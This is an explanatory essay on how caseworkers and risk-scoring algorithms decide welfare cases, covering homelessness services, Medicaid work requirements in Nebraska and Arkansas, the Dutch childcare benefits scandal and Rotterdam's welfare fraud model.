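benefit = chance of returning to homelessness after emergency shelter − chance of returning after transitional housing

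In 688 cases, the rules predicted shelter but the caseworker gave transitional housing. These households were less vulnerable than others for whom the rules predicted shelter, but they stood to gain more from the better option than randomly chosen groups of the same size. In another 749 cases, the rules predicted transitional housing but the caseworker gave shelter. These households were also less vulnerable than average, and the estimates suggest they lost no more from getting shelter instead than a random group would have. Caseworkers did not have these estimates, so they seem to have recognized from experience who would benefit.

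The formula measures the difference that help makes, unlike creaming, which favors people who are likely to do well anyway. A greater worry is that the estimates come from a statistical model, not an experiment. If caseworkers noticed something about a family that never entered the records, such as a relative willing to take them in, the estimated benefit of the housing could include the effect of that advantage.

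A more complex model predicted the caseworkers' decisions very accurately, and Pokharel and his coauthors find this consistency reassuring about fairness. But a caseworker who always penalized the same group would be just as predictable. Under one of the simple rules, men with low incomes qualified for transitional housing if they were young or had called the hotline before, while women had to be younger still. The researchers suggest this is because men more often had other problems, such as addiction or disability, which may be right but can't be inferred from the consistency of the decisions.

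### When officials receive a score

Many agencies give caseworkers a score and let them make the final decision. This could combine the strengths of the scoring system and the caseworker, or it could give caseworkers a reason that seems legitimate for acting on a stereotype.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the second possibility in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first experiment, participants did not trust the algorithm more than the expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority,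 and the source of the prediction made no significant difference.

A third experiment, with civil servants, did not reproduce this selective pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested. Civil servants may differ from the general public in other ways, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. Officials may follow algorithmic advice selectively, but the evidence that they do is weak.

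A score can also strengthen a preference unrelated to ethnicity. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 458 online workers chose between pairs of homeless households. Some favored households at higher risk of becoming homeless again, and others favored those at lower risk. Seeing risk scores strengthened both preferences and moved undecided participants toward the lower-risk households.

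Recent studies of real caseworkers in child protection are more encouraging. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or entered foster care, later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), another field experiment, found suggestive evidence that workers shifted investigations toward children more likely to come to harm, whatever the algorithm predicted. The score may have helped them mainly by freeing their attention for other facts.

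In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that the workers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. By contrast, *Routinized Deference* (2025) argues that workers short of time tend to accept what the algorithm recommends. Its evidence is indirect. After American agencies adopted screening algorithms, investigators confirmed maltreatment in a smaller share of cases, but the share could also have fallen because the mix of cases changed.

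In employment services, the results are less favorable to human judgment. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers predictions of how long jobseekers would stay unemployed, hoping they would do more for those at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed how they divided their effort, but not in the intended way.

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined what happened when Swedish caseworkers overruled an algorithm that recommended support programs for the jobseekers least likely to find work. Jobseekers booked a time slot and got whichever caseworker was assigned to it, so chance largely determined whether they met a lenient or a skeptical one. Rambjer estimates that the employment rate among people left to search alone was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, which suggests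 that caseworkers were worse at spotting who needed support. Only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm, and overruling it also reduced employment overall.

Poor prediction does not fully explain this. When caseworkers recorded that they had left someone to search alone because he would soon find work, they were right more often than chance. Rambjer concludes that they were probably also pursuing other goals. They gave natives more program places than the algorithm recommended, which resembles the public's preference for natives. But the algorithm had recommended immigrants more often than their actual job prospects justified, so the caseworkers were also correcting an imbalance. Natives had lower employment as a result, and immigrants' employment did not change.

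Taking decisions away from caseworkers can therefore remove a bias. A program that applied Florida's sanction rules without using names, or proxies for race, would treat Emily O'Brien and Lakisha Williams alike if they had the same record. It would also lack whatever the St. Louis caseworkers knew about their clients. But a model trained on caseworkers' past sanctions could learn to repeat their bias, even without data on race. If caseworkers sanction Black clients more readily, those clients build up longer records of sanctions, and a model that counts earlier sanctions will rate them as less compliant.

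## Work requirements in American Medicaid

When lawmakers write a judgment about who deserves help into a benefit rule, software can apply that judgment without learning from past decisions. A current example is Medicaid, the public health insurance program that the federal and state governments jointly fund for Americans with low incomes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let states extend Medicaid to more adults under 65. This expansion group makes up about 20 million of Medicaid's 82 million members, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services regulation *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026).

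The regulation carries out a law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. CMS's fact sheet, *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), explains the terms. Adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group, or in similar state programs, must spend 80 hours a month on work, community service or a work program, or study at least half-time. They can combine these activities. Earning $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage, also meets the requirement. The law applies in 43 states and Washington, D.C., which must start enforcing the requirement by January 1, 2027.

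Researchers have to guess what the designers of most risk scores thought of claimants, but the officials behind Medicaid's work requirements published their reasons. CMS writes that Medicaid should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout" for able-bodied adults. The agency wants to give priority to old people, disabled people, pregnant women and children. Europeans in van Oorschot's survey also ranked old and disabled people highest, though the survey did not cover pregnant women or children.

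### Which judgments the law contains

The table compares the main provisions with the cues that move public opinion.

| Provision | Lay cue | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours of work, service or study | Effort, reciprocity | Well, though looking for work is not by itself on the list |
| Exemption for disabled and "medically frail" people | Control, need | Well |
| Exemption for people caring for a child under 14 or a disabled person | Need, reciprocity | Partly; in the vignette experiments, dependants mattered little |
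| Exemption for veterans with a total disability rating | Reciprocity, need | Well |
| Upper age limit of 64 | Old age | Roughly; the public's sympathy does not start at 65 |
| Optional exception for counties with high unemployment | Control | Well |
| Exemption for people in addiction treatment | Control | Poorly, if people blame addicts for their condition |
| Exemption for prisoners | None | Poorly; people tend to hold criminal records against claimants |

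The law ignores whether someone resigned or was laid off and how many years he has worked, though both matter a great deal to the public. The Danes in Petersen's experiment rejected tougher work rules for people who had worked for many years, but a 63-year-old American who has paid taxes since he was 18 must meet the same 80-hour requirement as a 25-year-old.

The income test is also an imperfect measure of effort. Someone who earns $29 an hour reaches $580 in 20 hours, while a minimum-wage worker needs 80. Nebraska counts the income of the whole household, so a person without a job could pass because of a spouse's wages.

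### How the check works

Nebraska introduced the requirement on May 1, 2026, eight months before the deadline. *Nebraska Medicaid Work Requirements*, a presentation from the state's program (Kawamoto and Reigle, 2026), describes a check that works roughly as follows.

1. The state establishes whether a person belongs to the expansion group. Other members do not have to meet the requirement.
2. It searches the information it already holds for a qualifying activity or an exemption. About 90 days before a member's coverage runs out, it also reviews his medical claims for conditions and treatments that would exempt him.
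3. If the search finds one, the member has met the requirement and hears no more about it until the next renewal.
4. If it finds nothing, the state sends a request for information and a declaration form. The person has 30 days to respond.
5. If he does not respond, or his answer falls short, the state can refuse or end his coverage. The notice gives one of two reasons: failure to provide proof, or failure to meet the requirement.

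KFF Health News' *Trump's Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that Nebraska uses databases from credit agencies. Enrollees have to search 295 pages of medical codes to find out whether their condition qualifies, according to a policy analyst quoted by Ballotpedia. A caseworker might have judged whether a particular patient could work, but the software can only check for a listed code. States will spend an estimated average of $15 million each on the new systems and procedures, according to Mondaq's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule Imposing Medicaid Work Requirements for Expansion Populations*. Nebraska runs its own eligibility system, while many other states depend on contractors such as Deloitte.

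The Harvard health law center CHLPI (2026) reported before the launch that Nebraska's data already covered 60 to 72 percent of the expansion group. That left roughly 20,000 to 28,000 of the group's 70,000 members to supply information themselves. As in Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, the burden of proof falls on claimants the computer fails to clear.

People who say they work face the heaviest burden because they must send documents showing their hours or income. People who claim an exemption or say they volunteer only have to give details on a form and sign it under penalty of perjury. A cleaner paid in cash may therefore have more trouble proving 80 hours of work than a volunteer has declaring 80 hours of service.

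### Who falls through

Existing members with irregular hours have some leeway. In Nebraska, a member needs only one qualifying month since the last renewal, which currently usually means one month in twelve. Seasonal workers can average their income over six months. The leeway will shrink in 2027, when expansion-group members start renewing every six months. CMS says most states take 60 to 90 days to process renewals, so a state may start looking for a qualifying month when a member is only about three months into the new period. States may also require more than one qualifying month, though they cannot require the months to be consecutive.

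The rule is harder on new applicants, who must have done something that counts in the month before they apply. Suppose two men lose their jobs in staff cuts on March 31 and spend April looking for work. One is already on Medicaid, and he passes his July renewal because he worked in March. The other applies on May 1 and, unless he is exempt, fails because he did nothing in April that counts. Most people would call both men unlucky, and both are trying to find work.

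Unpaid care is another gap. Parents lose their exemption when their youngest child turns 14, unless they qualify on other grounds. Someone who looks after a disabled person can be exempt without being a relative or sharing a home, but CMS decided that the law does not cover care for chronically ill people who are not disabled. Even caregivers who qualify may not appear in any state database, in which case they have to notice the letter, understand it and return the form in time. Medical claims can also miss illnesses, since they only show conditions that a doctor has treated.

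*Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*, by the legal advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed, describes a legally blind mother. A state employee told her she would lose coverage when her youngest child turned 14. Her blindness should have exempted her from the work requirements, and she was not in the expansion group they apply to. Confirming this took her and her lawyer over an hour on the phone, because neither the state's website nor its letters showed which group she was in. She had considered having a medically necessary port removed before her coverage ended.

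The facts are less certain in a better-known case. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old with kidney cancer, canceled a scan after a hospital told him he had no insurance and a call-center worker said he had to work to keep it. *Medicaid's work rule is due January 1* (Salcedo, 2026) reports the state's reply that his coverage never lapsed and that it never applied the rule to him. If the state is right, confusion about the rule still led him to cancel the scan.

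By Nebraska Appleseed's count, Nebraska turned down 557 applications and ended coverage for 533 members through August because of the requirement. Both numbers are small for a group of 70,000, but the state had only begun checking members whose coverage ran out on or after July 31. The total could also be too low. Georgetown University Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that another 4,434 applicants could not enroll for "any other reason", a category the state had not explained.

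The same figures show that 92 percent of the members who lost coverage had not provided information the state asked for. Of those who kept it, 61 percent were exempt, mainly because they were parents or in poor health. Of the 2,449 who met the requirement through a qualifying activity, 97 percent did so based on their income, so the state rarely had to count anyone's hours.

The 92 percent figure shows only that people did not send what the state asked for. Critics of the requirement take it as proof that people lose their insurance because of red tape, not idleness, as in Galewitz's (2026) headline, *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. Some of those dropped were probably working or exempt, but others may have ignored the letter because they had nothing to report. The state could find out how many were eligible by investigating a random sample of the people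 it dropped.

### What happened in Arkansas

An earlier program in Arkansas offers better evidence. From June 2018, the state required Medicaid members aged 30 to 49 to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, at first only through a website. Anyone who didn't report enough hours in three months of a year lost coverage until the next January. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

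Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues surveyed low-income adults by telephone and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2019. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the share without insurance rose from 10.5 percent in 2016 to 14.5 percent in 2018. The researchers compared this group with other age groups and with people in other states, and found that Arkansas's work requirement had reduced coverage but had not significantly changed employment. More than 95 percent of the target group seemed to meet the requirement already or to qualify for an exemption. About a third of the people subject to it had heard nothing about it.

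If the 95 percent figure is roughly right, it explains why employment did not rise, since at most one person in twenty needed to change anything. The figure is self-reported, and the survey covered only the first months of the program. But in a later study, Sommers and his colleagues found that employment still had not risen and that most of the lost coverage returned after the judge's order. That return makes it more likely that the program caused the losses.

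The results may not carry over fully to the new law. Arkansas demanded proof for almost every month, while Nebraska asks existing members for proof for only one month. But the new law covers a much wider range of ages, and some states will be stricter than Nebraska. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that CMS expects 15 percent of enrollees to lose coverage, 9 percent because they do not meet the requirement and 6 percent, or two in five of those losing coverage, because of paperwork or other administrative barriers.

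### Is it a legitimate choice?

In a June 2025 poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, about two-thirds of American adults supported a work requirement for Medicaid. Support fell to roughly a third after the pollsters told supporters that most people on Medicaid already work or are unable to, and that many could lose coverage over paperwork. It rose to almost four in five after opponents heard that the rule could help reserve Medicaid for old people, disabled people and poor children. Each follow-up question gave only one side's argument, so the shifts probably exaggerate how easily people change their minds in ordinary life. Still, they fit Aarøe and Petersen's findings from comparing Danes with Americans. People largely agree that those who can work should, and their answers depend on whom they picture when they hear "Medicaid".

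Defenders of the requirement have a strong argument that it is a lawful democratic choice. Congress debated and passed the law in public, anyone can read the exemptions, and people who lose coverage can appeal. None of this is true of a secret fraud score. Food aid and cash welfare already carry work requirements, and taxpayers can reasonably ask for something in return from adults who are able to give it. On this view, an elected government should build the public's idea of reciprocity into its benefits systems, and opponents should try to change the law through elections.

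Supporters, including Nebraska's Medicaid director, also say the policy will push people out of poverty and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026). A government study projected that it could lift as many as 2.9 million people out of poverty, depending on conditions such as whether they can find jobs, as California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of Medicaid Community Engagement IFC* reports. The Arkansas results are evidence against a rise in employment but not against the savings, which come largely from covering fewer people. The Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

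Someone who supports the requirement out of fairness to taxpayers should care about its accuracy, even if he doesn't care whether it creates jobs, because a rule meant to reward contribution fails by its own standard when a woman with three jobs loses her insurance over a form. The main objection to the democratic argument is that voters approved a work test, but the state may be testing whether people open their mail and keep their payslips. People with unstable housing, mental illness or little English are likely to do worse on that kind of test for reasons unrelated to their willingness to work.

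Defenders can reply that bad administration should be fixed. The law already requires states to search their own data before asking anyone for proof, and Dan Brillman, who runs the Medicaid office at CMS, says that people the data can clear should not have to hunt for documents. Better data would certainly help many workers, but it would do less for people whose contributions leave no record. Driving an elderly neighbor to the doctor every day generally does not count as community service, because no organization can confirm it. Court-ordered service in an approved program can count, as the National Law Review explains, though few people would see it as a sign of good character.

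### Courts and delays in late 2026

The medical exemption shows how an agency can make a legislature's judgment harsher. Congress exempted people with serious medical conditions. CMS added that the condition must significantly limit a person's ability to meet the requirement, so the test became whether the illness excuses someone from working rather than how ill they are. Salcedo reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down this extra test on October 29. CMS has told states they need not apply it, though it reportedly plans to appeal.

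On November 13, the federal government offered states a grace period on enforcing Medicaid work requirements, and they have until December 11 to decide whether to take it. *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months* (Landi, 2026) explains that participating states will not deny or end coverage for noncompliance before July 2027. They must still check compliance, and what members do before July can affect their coverage afterward. In North Carolina, which has accepted the offer for more than 740,000 people, a July renewal will depend on what the member did between January and June.

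By contrast, KFF's early 2026 survey, *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, found that seven states planned to start early or to verify compliance more strictly than the law requires. Iowa, Montana and Nebraska were among those planning an early start.

Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., have asked for a delay to the work requirement that could last until the end of 2028, according to a Georgetown University count that Salcedo cites. On November 5, Oregon, Minnesota, New Mexico and Washington State sued, arguing that Congress cannot threaten their existing Medicaid money to make them enforce the requirement. They are asking the court to let them decline it, not to abolish it everywhere. If they win, each state's voters and legislators would have more say over whether poor adults must work to get Medicaid.

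## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Congress wrote its view of who deserves Medicaid into the work requirement. Dutch law on childcare benefits contained no comparable judgment about migrants, since foreign parents living lawfully in the Netherlands could generally claim the same help as citizens. But the tax authority, which pays the benefits, checked parents of foreign descent more often than others and more often marked them as fraudsters. It falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud and made many of them repay the entire benefit. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

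Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on an algorithm that scored applications for risk. The algorithm was one of several ways officials found parents to investigate, and it did not decide how much anyone had to repay.

### The allowance and the repayment rule

The childcare allowance (*kinderopvangtoeslag*), introduced in 2005, covers part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96 percent for the poorest families and about a third for families with high incomes. Parents receive the money in advance, based on their own estimates of their income and hours of childcare. The tax authority's benefits office works out the final amount after the year ends, so a parent who earned more than expected has to pay some of the money back.

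The law originally required the office to recover every euro a parent owed, with no reduction for hardship, according to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). Amnesty International reports that the office could take back the whole allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract or a parent paying her own share of the costs late or only in part. Suppose a mother had childcare costs of €12,000, received €10,800 in benefits and paid €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. A fair correction might be about €200, but the office could demand all €10,800. Poor parents stood to lose the most because they had received the largest allowances.

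Dutch politicians had worried about welfare fraud since the 1980s. The allowance was an easy target for fraud because the office paid first and checked later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how political choices pushed the office toward fighting fraud from 2011 onward. The "Bulgarian fraud" case added to the pressure. A criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them and claimed benefits in their names, and the Bulgarians went home with some cash.

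In 2013 the office began using the risk algorithm and a special team to look for organized fraud. It also had to show that its new methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Amnesty International points out that this gave officials a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

### The risk classification model

The office used its risk classification model for both childcare and housing benefits from April 2013 to November 2019, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The stated aims were to protect applicants from mistakes and to prevent abuse. The first aim was reasonable, since a parent whose error is found before payment avoids a large debt later.

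1. Data analysts and enforcement staff chose which facts about applicants to offer the model as indicators, based on past experience, as the government explained in a letter that the Tweede Kamer (2021) published.
2. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model calculated which indicators best separated the two, and the office regularly added new examples.
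3. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator. The model used it to give every new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. Each month, the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. In another description, the office said that officials checked nearly everything above 0.8, plus the highest scores below that.
5. The office held back payment until an official had reviewed the application, and usually asked the parent for documents.

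The model used several dozen indicators, including the distance between a family's home and the childcare provider, and "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The director of the benefits office told the data protection authority that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score on its own. The model treated people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, and did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. The surviving records show that the citizenship indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, though the tax authority says it had used the indicator since 2013.

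Officials could see that an application had a high risk score, but not which indicators had produced it, so they had to guess the reason. The file showed the applicant's nationality, and an official might have assumed that a foreign nationality explained the score. No one has shown how often this happened.

Citizenship has some legal relevance to the allowance because foreign parents must be living in the country lawfully to qualify. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and instead used foreign citizenship as a general warning sign.

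The office dropped the indicator in 2018 after finding that it no longer helped predict errors. It said that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of mistakes. If so, many of the earlier mistakes by non-citizens probably came from difficulty with the rules or the form rather than dishonesty. The indicator may also have looked more useful than it was. If the training examples came mostly from applications officials had chosen to check, the model had the selective labels problem described earlier.

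In 2022 the government analyzed whom the model had selected and told the Tweede Kamer that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented. An appendix, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 23 percent of the selected applicants had a partner, compared with 86 percent of the comparison group. Social assistance amounted to €1,172 for the selected applicants and €123 for the comparison group.

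The same analysis found that a second indicator, how long a person had held a citizen service number, had a discriminatory effect, according to a report published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). Immigrants get the number when they register in the country, so the indicator can act as a proxy for recent arrival. Recent arrival also lowered support for claimants in the Dutch survey experiment.

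The model's focus on poor and single parents fits folk judgments of who deserves help less well, because people tend to see greater need as a reason to help. Low-income parents receive larger allowances, and their hours and earnings may change more often, so their claims may have contained more errors.

### Other routes to an investigation

Fraud investigators found many parents without using the model. A team called CAF, which operated from 2013 to 2018, looked for people who organized benefit fraud, often through childcare agencies. It also investigated the parents who used those agencies.

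When a tip came in, the team routinely looked up the nationalities of the parents involved. The tax authority told the data protection authority that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighborhood, could suggest organized fraud. This reasoning had some basis, since the group behind the Bulgarian fraud had recruited people from one country. But in at least two cases in 2014, the office retrieved data on every applicant of a particular nationality.

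The first case began with false tax deductions for gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, sent from one internet address connected to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Investigators suspected that someone was exploiting Ghanaians, but the benefits office retrieved the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for benefits since the start of 2013. Of these applicants, 6,047 had applied for the childcare allowance. The office's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. Amnesty International writes that all 6,047 came under investigation. The tax authority said it had not investigated Ghanaian applicants any further, but the data protection authority could not verify this.

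In the second case, two citizen service numbers from an earlier fraud investigation had become active again. The office retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for the childcare allowance in the second half of 2013. It considered 246 of these applicants risky and decided to send them letters.

A separate, simple rule, "high allowance, high risk", selected parents who received large sums. The rule did not use nationality, but it was likely to select poor parents and parents with several children because they received larger allowances.

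The tax authority also kept a blacklist of almost 250,000 people, the Fraude Signalerings Voorziening (FSV). Some had committed fraud and others were only suspected of it, but officials did not always distinguish between the two. People on the list could face stricter checks or be unable to get an affordable payment plan.

The office could label parents who owed money as cases of "intent or gross negligence". It was supposed to prove that the parent had acted deliberately or very carelessly, but between 2012 and 2019 it applied the label automatically to debts above a certain amount, which Amnesty International gives as €3,000. This simple rule treated the size of a debt as proof of guilt. Parents with the label could not get a payment plan based on what they could afford, and had to repay everything within 24 months. For a debt of €24,000, that meant €1,000 a month. Some 25,000 to 35,000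 people received the label, and a later sample suggested that it was wrong in 94 percent of cases.

The routes also overlapped, since CAF staff sometimes looked up the model's scores for parents connected to a tip. The government acknowledged in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2022) that officials had used the scores for more than selecting applications.

### The figures for 2014 and 2018

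After receiving dozens of complaints about discrimination, the Institute obtained data on everyone who received the allowance in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). It classified people as of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, even alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. It classified everyone else as of Dutch descent.

| Route or label | Dutch descent, 2014 | Foreign descent, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
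|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| High-allowance rule | 0.48% | 2.63% | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF investigation | 0.07% | 1.05% | 16.10 | CAF had ended |
| Intent or gross negligence | 0.48% | 3.25% | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV blacklist | 1.59% | 7.82% | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The figures for the last two rows are less certain. The Institute had to search officials' notes for the label of intent or gross negligence, and it could not tell whether the childcare allowance was the reason a parent was on the blacklist.

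To show what an odds ratio of 3.52 means, the Institute imagined a population with equal numbers of people of Dutch and foreign descent:

3.52 / (1 + 3.52) ≈ 0.78

Of every 100 people selected from this population, 78 would be of foreign descent and 22 of Dutch descent. The same calculation for CAF gives 94 and 6. Both calculations treat the odds ratio as the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection, which is accurate enough when only a small share of people are selected.

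The Institute's blacklist figures imply that about 15 percent of recipients in 2018 were of foreign descent. On that basis, recipients of foreign descent made up roughly 39 percent of the people selected by the high-allowance rule. Most of those selected were therefore of Dutch descent, even though a parent of foreign descent was much more likely to be selected.

The gap was far smaller in the routine checks the office made when it settled the final allowance. In 2014 these checks covered 16.56 percent of recipients of foreign descent and 10.37 percent of those of Dutch descent. In 2018 the figures were 21.17 and 17.82 percent.

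The gaps remained when the Institute compared parents of the same sex, parents with similar numbers of children, or parents who used the same type of childcare. In 2014, for example, the odds ratio for all checks together was 2.77 among parents who used childminders and 2.09 among those who used childcare centers. But the Institute looked at these factors one at a time and did not adjust for income, the size of the allowance or whether a parent was single, all of which could explain part of the difference.

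The data also do not show how often each group made mistakes. American researchers could estimate this from random tax audits, but the Institute had no such sample. It was looking for enough evidence to create a legal presumption of indirect discrimination and did not try to establish what caused the difference. The presumption would require the tax authority to justify the difference.

The citizenship indicator cannot explain the whole gap. The model treated dual nationals as Dutch, so this indicator could not raise their scores. Yet in 2014 the model selected 1.43 percent of dual nationals, compared with 0.33 percent of people of Dutch descent. Other indicators, perhaps income or the age of the citizen service number, must have caused this difference. Even without the citizenship indicator, many parents of foreign descent would still have been more likely to be selected than those of Dutch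 descent.

### Was it racial profiling?

Amnesty International argues that the use of citizenship in the model amounted to racial profiling, and that it shows the people behind the model assumed people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. The government replied in 2021 that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This reply is weak, because a model that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else is using nationality, even if it treats a Ghanaian and a German alike.

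The data protection authority had already concluded that the indicator discriminated by nationality without an objective justification. The state secretary for finance endorsed its conclusions, as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) records. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, according to the trade publication Computable.

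Whether this was also discrimination by race depends partly on the legal definition. The data protection authority found discrimination by nationality but not by race. The Institute disagreed on race, because under Dutch equal treatment law race includes descent and national or ethnic origin.

Amnesty's claim about motive is harder to establish. Staff chose the indicators from past experience, and may have included citizenship because of prejudice, memories of the Bulgarian fraud or a real pattern of mistakes. We can't tell which from the indicator's presence alone. The model then gave citizenship weight because it was associated with incorrect applications in the training examples.

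Officials' behavior outside the model is better evidence of prejudice. According to Amnesty, some officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". People from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens, so the citizenship indicator would not have affected them. Another official asked in an email for an overview of applications by "ethnicity" to see whether anything looked strange. The tax authority later said the official had meant nationality.

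In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. The misstatements make the tax authority's account of its motives harder to trust, but they do not prove that officials meant to discriminate.

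The government's position changed over time, and in a 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer it accepted that official procedures can disadvantage people because of their ethnic origin even when nobody intends this. It also acknowledged institutional racism in the use of the blacklist. The evidence about the model supports a finding of unintended discrimination better than it supports Amnesty's claim about what the designers believed. This distinction matters less for the searches by nationality, because officials deliberately singled out Ghanaians and Bulgarians.

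### Where the harm came from

The model selected a small share of parents in any one year. It picked out around 1,800 people in 2018, judging by the Institute's percentages, though the total over six years would be much higher. Selection by itself meant a delayed payment and a request for documents. This could be serious for a family that needed the money for childcare, but it did not necessarily lead to ruinous debt. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal.

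The repayment rule had much more effect on how badly a family suffered. If the office had corrected small errors in proportion, many of the parents it caught would have owed little. Parliament had passed a law that left no room for leniency, and officials applied it even more harshly. They demanded whole allowances back over minor omissions, assumed bad intent when debts were large, and often refused to tell parents what evidence was missing. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the office for being disproportionately harsh. A government advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

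The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the strict recovery policy until October 2019, when it decided that the law left room to consider the consequences for parents. It reached this decision before parliament amended the repayment rule, which suggests that judges could have read the law this way earlier and limited the damage.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice". The government promised them at least €30,000 each. A second parliamentary inquiry, in its 2024 report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), held parliament, the government and the courts responsible.

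The model influenced which parents suffered more than how severely they suffered. If the office had chosen the same number of applications at random, the repayment rule would have been just as harsh, but fewer of the affected parents would have been of foreign descent. The same is true of CAF, where the gap was even wider. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that about half of the officially recognized victims were born abroad. All the routes contributed to this figure, so it does not measure how much of the inequality came from the model.

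### The State Commission's advice

In June 2026 the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism published its final report. According to NL Times' *State commission* (2026), the commission found discrimination in the government's "laws, rules, systems and working methods". It recommended that the government stop profiling citizens, test for discrimination throughout the public sector and strengthen the law.

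A ban on profiling would prevent agencies from searching for all Ghanaian applicants or using citizenship in their models. Agencies could still check people at random or follow up specific contradictions, such as two claims for the same child. But some fraud would probably go undetected for longer, because investigators could no longer concentrate on the applications that seemed riskiest.

It is less clear whether a ban would cover the high-allowance rule, which used only an amount of money and still selected parents of foreign descent far more often. The commission's proposed discrimination tests could reveal such effects, but only with data on people's origins. The Institute was able to do its study because the tax authority had recorded applicants' nationalities, including dual nationalities that, according to the data protection authority, the tax authority should not have kept.

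## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Journalists obtained Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and ran it themselves, whereas outsiders could study the childcare benefits model only through official descriptions and counts of the parents it selected. Rotterdam pays benefits to about 30,000 people and regularly checks whether they still qualify. From 2017, it used a machine-learning model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped build to choose some of the people to check. The city took over development in 2018 and suspended the model in 2021.

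The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for systems of this kind. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons, but it sent charts of the data and accidentally left the real records in the charts' source code. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. With them, the journalists could give the model real or altered records and see how the scores changed. They tested the version the city used in 2020 and 2021.

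### How the model worked

The developers trained the model on the records of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. Each record was labeled "fraud" or "no fraud", though the "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes. The developers used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

1. A tree sorts people with up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman. Each path through the questions ends in a number.
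2. The first tree gives a rough estimate of who broke the rules. The software compares this estimate with the labels.
3. The software builds another tree to correct the errors that remain.
4. It repeats this until there are 500 trees, adds up each person's numbers and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

An early tree might give a high number to everyone who speaks poor Dutch. If the files show few violations among those who also live alone, a later tree can subtract from their scores. The same trait can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

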